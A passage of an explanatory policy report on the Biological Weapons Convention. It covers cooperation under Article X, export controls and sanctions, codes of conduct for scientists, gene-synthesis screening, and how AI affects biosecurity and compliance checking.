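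The authors' other recommendations are easier to carry out. Countries without spare money can share experience through regional workshops, laboratory twinning or courses that train participants to teach others. In the formal talks, they recommend that states adopt the cooperation and science mechanisms together, perhaps with a commitment to negotiate on the remaining subjects.

### Export controls and sanctions

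Governments license exports of dual-use biological equipment and materials to keep them out of weapons programmes. Many follow the standards of the Australia Group, a forum of exporting countries that coordinates these rules. Critics object that a limited group of countries decides for everyone else and that its members do not publish their reasons for refusing a sale. A refused buyer therefore cannot contest the decision or correct whatever caused it.

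Interviewees from every regional and income group broadly supported export controls. Many saw Article III, which forbids helping anyone to acquire biological weapons, and Article X as "two sides of the same coin". Some, including non-aligned interviewees, said controls make cooperation easier because they reassure everyone that the buyer has proper safeguards. This apparent agreement means less because several of the strongest critics were not interviewed. Even among those interviewed, one non-aligned delegation said that governments could easily manipulate the rules to block legitimate work.

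Some states want to bring export controls under the BWC and create a body to hear disputes over refused transfers. Supporters say this would give every state party a say and a means of appeal. Opponents reply that the treaty makes each state responsible for preventing proliferation, and that rules made by consensus could be weaker. The authors expect many governments to reject outside rulings on their exports. They suggest consultations under Article V, or a study of recurring obstacles. A consultation could at least provide the missing reasons for a refusal, though it could not reverse the decision.

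Sanctions are punitive, unlike export controls, but can have similar effects. They usually exempt medical and humanitarian goods, and several interviewees cited figures showing very few refusals. Those figures leave out orders that suppliers never try to fill because licensing is too much trouble or they fear offending a government in a country where they do business. One independent expert described serious difficulty obtaining supplies for medical research, including vaccine development.

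The authors conclude that blocked transfers are probably the exception, but concede that a few could matter a great deal to a poor country or a single institute. They call for more data, which both sides need because sanctions could do harm even where refusal rates are low, and nobody can tell from individual cases how common that harm is.

At the August 2026 session, India and Norway led talks on sanctions and trade restrictions and reported "a very slim and a very narrow landing zone". States then provisionally agreed on a paragraph about transfer restrictions that recalls what earlier Review Conferences had said, though one of its two sub-paragraphs remained open. Repeating old language allows the report to move forward but offers nothing new to buyers who have been refused.

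### How Russia recast cooperation as a violation

Joint projects can also prompt accusations. In 2022, Russia complained about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, having earlier made similar allegations about Georgia. In such partnerships, one government pays for another's laboratory, which may store dangerous local pathogens so that doctors can recognise them. Because the treaty's ban depends on purpose, an accuser can easily misrepresent these projects by describing the money, building and samples accurately but claiming that their purpose is hostile.

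At the consultative meeting Russia requested, several states, including Australia, Canada and Norway, answered that this kind of work was a prime example of Article X in practice. They warned that the allegations could discourage future partnerships. Shearer and colleagues share this concern, although they identify no project that a government abandoned for this reason.

The authors think that publishing details of joint work in advance could make false stories less effective. In Ukraine, published records did not stop Russia from accusing the partners, but such records give other governments something to check accusations against. Under the Working Group's 2025 draft, states would be asked to include cooperation projects in their annual declarations, which would put more of this information in one place.

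The issue persists, and UNODA lists an event at the August 2026 session on disinformation as a threat to the BWC. Canada and an international partnership against weapons of mass destruction organised it, and a researcher from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was among the speakers.

### Does cooperation make compliance more certain?

The study's subtitle refers to building assurance through cooperation, but the study's case for this is mostly indirect. Assistance can help a government pass the laws the treaty requires, secure its laboratories and complete its declarations. An agreed standard for Article X would let others assess whether states were meeting it. The study also expresses hope that settling the cooperation mechanism would leave negotiators more time for verification.

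The interviews best support the point about capacity. One delegation said its government had received help with its annual declaration and then shared what it had learned with countries in its region. The International Science Council's *Compliance and verification BWC* (2025) proposes grading states' compliance, which would likewise direct help through the cooperation mechanism.

The interviews offer much less support for the idea that cooperation makes governments more confident that a partner has no weapons programme. The team asked about experience of assistance, the purpose of Article X, export controls and possible improvements, and the paper reports no case in which a joint project changed one government's judgement of another's compliance. The closest evidence is the remark that export controls reassure suppliers, but this reassurance is about a buyer's safeguards rather than its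 government's intentions.

Scientists who work in a foreign laboratory for years may well notice things they would miss on a short, staged visit. But like peer reviewers, they learn nothing about sites they never see, and the governments that most suspect one another are the least likely to share a laboratory.

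## Scientists' norms and the governance of synthetic biology and AI

The treaty binds governments, but scientists do the work it restricts. On 4 April 2022, Gronvall told diplomats preparing for the Ninth Review Conference that scientists were still not fully aware of the security implications of their research. She was speaking for her employer, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2022), so the statement gives the Center's position, not just her own.

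Gronvall urged states parties to welcome the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a set of principles for scientists' codes of conduct, and to publicize them to everyone from policymakers to laboratory researchers. She also asked states to debate what "verification" and "compliance" mean, as the first assurance study had recommended.

### The Tianjin Guidelines

The guidelines grew out of a Chinese proposal for a model code under the treaty. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center and the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, finished developing them in 2021. The Center was therefore asking governments to welcome guidelines it had helped write.

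Under the ten principles, researchers should obey the law, consider possible misuse throughout a project and take care when publishing results that could do harm. Institutions should train their staff and supervise risky work. The principles are general, so each government, university or company has to turn them into its own rules. A university might, for example, require a committee to review certain experiments before they begin.

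The Center hoped that formal recognition would encourage states to recommit to reducing risks at home. There was some precedent, since the Eighth Review Conference had encouraged the "voluntary development, adoption and promulgation" of codes in 2016, according to *The vital importance of a web of prevention*. But the Ninth, which produced no article-by-article review, ended without endorsing the guidelines, which remain voluntary. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has published ethical guidelines for chemists, but the BWC has no comparable organisation to promote a code while its members disagree.

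### Why a treaty between states needs scientists

Gronvall's own reasons for involving scientists appear in her earlier work on synthetic biology, a field that aims to make living things easier to engineer. In *Mitigating the Risks of Synthetic Biology*, Gronvall (2015) wrote that biology's dual-use nature makes a verification mechanism "unfeasible", a blunter judgment than any in the later joint studies. But she credited the treaty with reinforcing the norm against biological weapons and giving governments a place to discuss accidents and misuse. If the treaty works mainly through this norm, its success depends heavily on whether the people capable of making such weapons share it.

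New technology has also made laboratory security rules less effective, because they mostly restrict access to dangerous microbes. Gronvall (2016) pointed out in *Synthetic Biology*, a presentation of her book of that name at the Eighth Review Conference, that misuse no longer requires such access. Gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order, can recreate some viruses without a sample. She concluded that nobody could rule out misuse and that governments should also prepare to respond to it.

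National rules also have limited reach. In October 2014 the United States paused funding for experiments that give pathogens new abilities, after a dispute over work on bird flu. Gronvall noted in 2015 that laboratories in several other countries were probably continuing such research and that nothing prevented more laboratories from starting it. Scientists in those countries read the same journals and attend the same conferences, so a professional norm might influence them even though an American rule does not apply to them.

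In *Safety, security, and serving the public interest in synthetic biology*, Gronvall (2018) argued that scientists should help write policy in this field because sound policy requires technical expertise. They also have a selfish reason to help, because an accident or attack could lead to rules out of proportion to the risk. She had seen this after the anthrax letters of 2001, when some new American regulations improved security but others only made research slower and more expensive.

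She added that governments cannot assemble this expertise quickly. When a presidential commission examined synthetic biology in 2010, it could call on scholars whom the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation had already paid to study the subject. (The foundation also supported her book.) The commission concluded that no new regulations were needed at the time.

The people who understand the research best often have a stake in keeping the rules light, which is a problem for this argument. Still, there is some historical support for scientists. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) compares the BWC with the Asilomar meeting of February 1975, where biologists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different sources. Individual scientists organised Asilomar, while governments negotiated the BWC, which took effect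 a month later. But Asilomar concerned research that its participants did openly and wanted to continue, so it is a better precedent for preventing accidents than for preventing secret weapons work.

Gronvall did not take the norm for granted. In 2018 she wrote that experts do not know why biotechnology has so rarely been misused, even though the materials and methods are not hard to get. She found the erosion of the norm against chemical weapons "alarming" and thought it a bad sign for biology.

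### What codes of conduct can change

*Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, which describes a Swiss initiative, compares eight codes. Many start from the principle that life scientists have a duty to limit the harm their results could cause, including through misuse by other people. Under the practical rules that follow, researchers should routinely assess their projects, change them to reduce risks, report problems, protect sensitive data and train others.

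Such rules can help in an honest laboratory, where the most likely failing is that nobody has thought about misuse. The profession can also penalise people who ignore its standards. BRINK's *Synthetic Biology* gives the example of a Chinese team that edited the genes of nonviable human embryos. *Nature* and *Science* both rejected the paper, partly on ethical grounds, but the team had already done the experiments.

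Rejection by a journal matters only to scientists who want to publish. Gronvall noted in 2015 that the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of scientists in its secret weapons programme. A voluntary code would have given them no legal duty to refuse and no protection if they did. The objection that codes bind no one and cannot stop a state programme is therefore correct. A code becomes binding only when a government, funder or employer writes it into a law, grant or contract, and a government that wants weapons will not enforce it against itself.

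Codes might still help to expose such a programme. Gronvall argued that without an informant, a defector or an open declaration, outsiders would see no obvious sign that a state or group was using synthetic biology to make a weapon. Scientists who know what the treaty forbids may be more likely to recognise illegal work and report it. This is only a hope, and informing on one's own government can be extremely dangerous.

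Voluntary rules have more effect where a company controls something that a would-be attacker needs. A gene-synthesis company can check who is ordering DNA and whether the sequence matches a dangerous pathogen, and it can refuse and report a suspicious order. Many companies were already screening orders this way in 2015 under an industry code and American government guidance. Gronvall wanted the United States to persuade other countries, especially China, to issue similar guidance, and suggested BWC meetings as one place to do so.

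Customers can avoid screening by going to a company that doesn't do it. Gronvall (2022), in *Strengthening Security for Gene Synthesis*, also noted that academic laboratories and biotechnology companies make DNA themselves, so checks by specialist suppliers cannot cover everything. A common legal requirement would close more of the gap in screening than a code would, but the United States cannot impose one on foreign companies.

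### From synthetic biology to AI

Gronvall has done little work on AI. Her joint 2024 study of annual declarations treats AI as a tool for reading the forms, and her main work on synthetic biology predates current AI models. Others at her Center have addressed the subject more directly. One of them, Pannu, testified about it to a congressional subcommittee in December 2025 (*Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, Pannu 2025).

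The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says on its *AIxBio* page that governance should at least cover AI that makes it much easier to revive dangerous viruses that have died out or survive only in laboratories, or to create new pathogens capable of starting pandemics in people, animals or plants. The Center also expects AI to bring large benefits for medicine and outbreak detection. These are the Center's positions, and nothing ties them to Gronvall personally.

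Her older argument about gene-synthesis companies now applies to AI companies too, because they can also see some suspicious requests that no government would see. Kaelber (2026) reports in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its Claude model for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. The cases came to light because the company looked for misuse and chose to publish what it found, and a less careful company might do neither.

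Panjabi (2026) argues in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that there should be clear triggers for action before a crisis. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework for controlling certain biological data much as hospitals control health records, according to OODA Loop's *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*. Timing matters because nobody can recall data once they are on the open web.

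### A standing body for scientific advice

The Working Group's draft report includes a science advisory body that would give researchers a formal role in the treaty. UNU-CRIS, a United Nations University institute, suggests that this body could make life scientists more aware of security as well as advise states. Experts already discuss new science at the biennial Spiez Convergence conference in Switzerland, but the conference is not a treaty body.

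Under a leading "hybrid" proposal, a group open to experts from every state party would gather information on a subject, and a smaller group would then examine it. The InterAcademy Partnership tested both stages using AI as the subject. It held an open-format meeting online in November 2023. For the second stage, in Trieste, Italy, on 27–28 February 2024, it invited 38 participants from 32 countries and 20 online observers.

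The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* records that participants thought AI-aided protein design was immediately relevant to the treaty and could merit a temporary working group of specialists. They stressed that AI needs continuous review and suggested a primer to explain the technology to diplomats. They informally endorsed the report, which contained no recommendations.

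The trial showed that scientists from countries with poor relations could produce a joint assessment. One rapporteur was Iranian, and a vice-chair and the science adviser were American. But the trial was easier than real advisory work because the organisers chose the participants, nobody could attribute remarks to them, and no government had to act on the result. A real advisory body would face arguments over its membership and subjects, and its advice could embarrass a state party.

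Parts of the Trieste assessment are also out of date. The report said that AI could not reason its way to research questions and hypotheses, and that protein design tools did not extend to systems as complex as viruses, though participants expected some of these limits to ease. By spring 2026, according to *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), protein design tools had improved, and AI systems able to write, run and correct code had opened computational biology to many more researchers. *Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026) adds that AI models now outperform experts in tests of laboratory troubleshooting.

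The report also said that AI produces digital designs, and that turning one into a biological agent takes a laboratory, equipment and skilled people. That point has held up better. Better advice from AI may reduce the skill needed, but it is uncertain by how much. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, said in its review of 2025 that it was still unclear how test scores translate into real-world danger.

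The speed of these changes is a strong argument for a standing body. States that waited for the next Review Conference could be relying on a five-year-old assessment, and the Trieste report needed revision in about half that time.

### AI as a way to check compliance

AI could also help governments use the annual declarations. Interviewees in the 2024 study thought it might translate them cheaply and pick out trends or changes from earlier years. Shearer and colleagues report that the interviewees also saw three obstacles. A small error in an unofficial translation could affect whether an activity appeared to comply with the treaty. The tools tend to need large amounts of training data, and there are few declarations. Governments also might not let an outside company's software process restricted declarations.

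The concern about training data is less serious now because a general-purpose language model, already trained on vast amounts of other text, can compare two declarations without training on thousands of them. But the small number of declarations still makes it hard to establish what a normal one looks like, particularly for countries that rarely file.

Restricted access may be more of a political problem than a technical one. A state party could analyse the restricted declarations with a model on its own computers. A shared analysis would be more useful to small delegations, but states would have to agree on who ran the software and who saw the results. Even then, AI could analyse only what governments had chosen to declare. It might detect that a laboratory had disappeared from a form, but someone would still have to ask why.

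In a September 2025 speech to the United Nations, President Trump proposed an AI system to verify compliance with the BWC. Giordano (2025), a scholar at the US National Defense University, calls the intention promising in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, but warns that hostile actors could modify the same algorithms to undermine both the treaty and the monitoring.

Such a system could go beyond the declarations by using the satellite images and trade records that NTI's team proposed to combine. It would have the same limit, because it could flag an unusual purchase but not explain it. A government accused by an American system could also easily reply that the United States had chosen the data and built the model.

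The Trieste participants recognised part of this problem, noting that AI tools used in decisions must be explainable and that people must be able to validate the results. For compliance, that would mean showing other governments the evidence and methods behind an accusation, some of which intelligence agencies might want to keep secret. The participants also warned that AI could spread disinformation about compliance, so it might produce false accusations as well as help to check them.

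AI monitoring also poses a diplomatic risk. The United States has questioned the words "legally-binding" in the draft verification text. If it offered AI monitoring as a replacement for inspections, rather than as a way to decide where inspectors should go, states could receive more warnings without gaining any means of resolving them.

### Has technology outgrown the treaty?

Giordano argues that the treaty's drafters had in mind state programmes that grew pathogens in secure facilities. Today universities, start-ups and contract laboratories have many of the relevant capabilities, and researchers can send genetic sequences and laboratory instructions across borders as data. The "weapon" may be a series of steps carried out in several places rather than a stored object. He sees a "profound mismatch" between what the treaty prohibits and what it can monitor or govern in practice, though he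 does not consider it obsolete.

The purpose-based ban has held up well as technology has changed, and it covers a toxin designed with AI as fully as it covers anthrax. Giordano is most persuasive about the stage before anyone has made a weapon. An automated laboratory that can quickly design and test new organisms may be useful for both vaccines and weapons, and the treaty does not specify when building one becomes preparation for war. Governments that distrust each other will probably disagree about when it does.

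He is also right that a treaty between states has limited reach over private groups. Article IV and Resolution 1540 rely on each government to control these groups. Some governments do this much better than others, and a group can look for the country with the weakest controls.

To close these gaps, Giordano proposes a regularly updated annex on new technologies, with shared definitions and a list of signs of suspicious activity. Frequent updates are unlikely because states parties would have to agree on them by consensus. The proposed science body could meet some of the same needs without changing the treaty, by explaining how new methods relate to the existing ban.

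His other proposals are closer to Gronvall's. He wants worldwide standards for screening DNA orders and a forum where companies and scientists could develop norms outside the treaty's procedures. Willing governments and companies could start on both without waiting for negotiations in Geneva. These measures would work best against small groups that rely on commercial suppliers. A government with its own DNA synthesis equipment and AI models could avoid the checks, so detecting a state programme would still depend on intelligence, informants and access to its laboratories.
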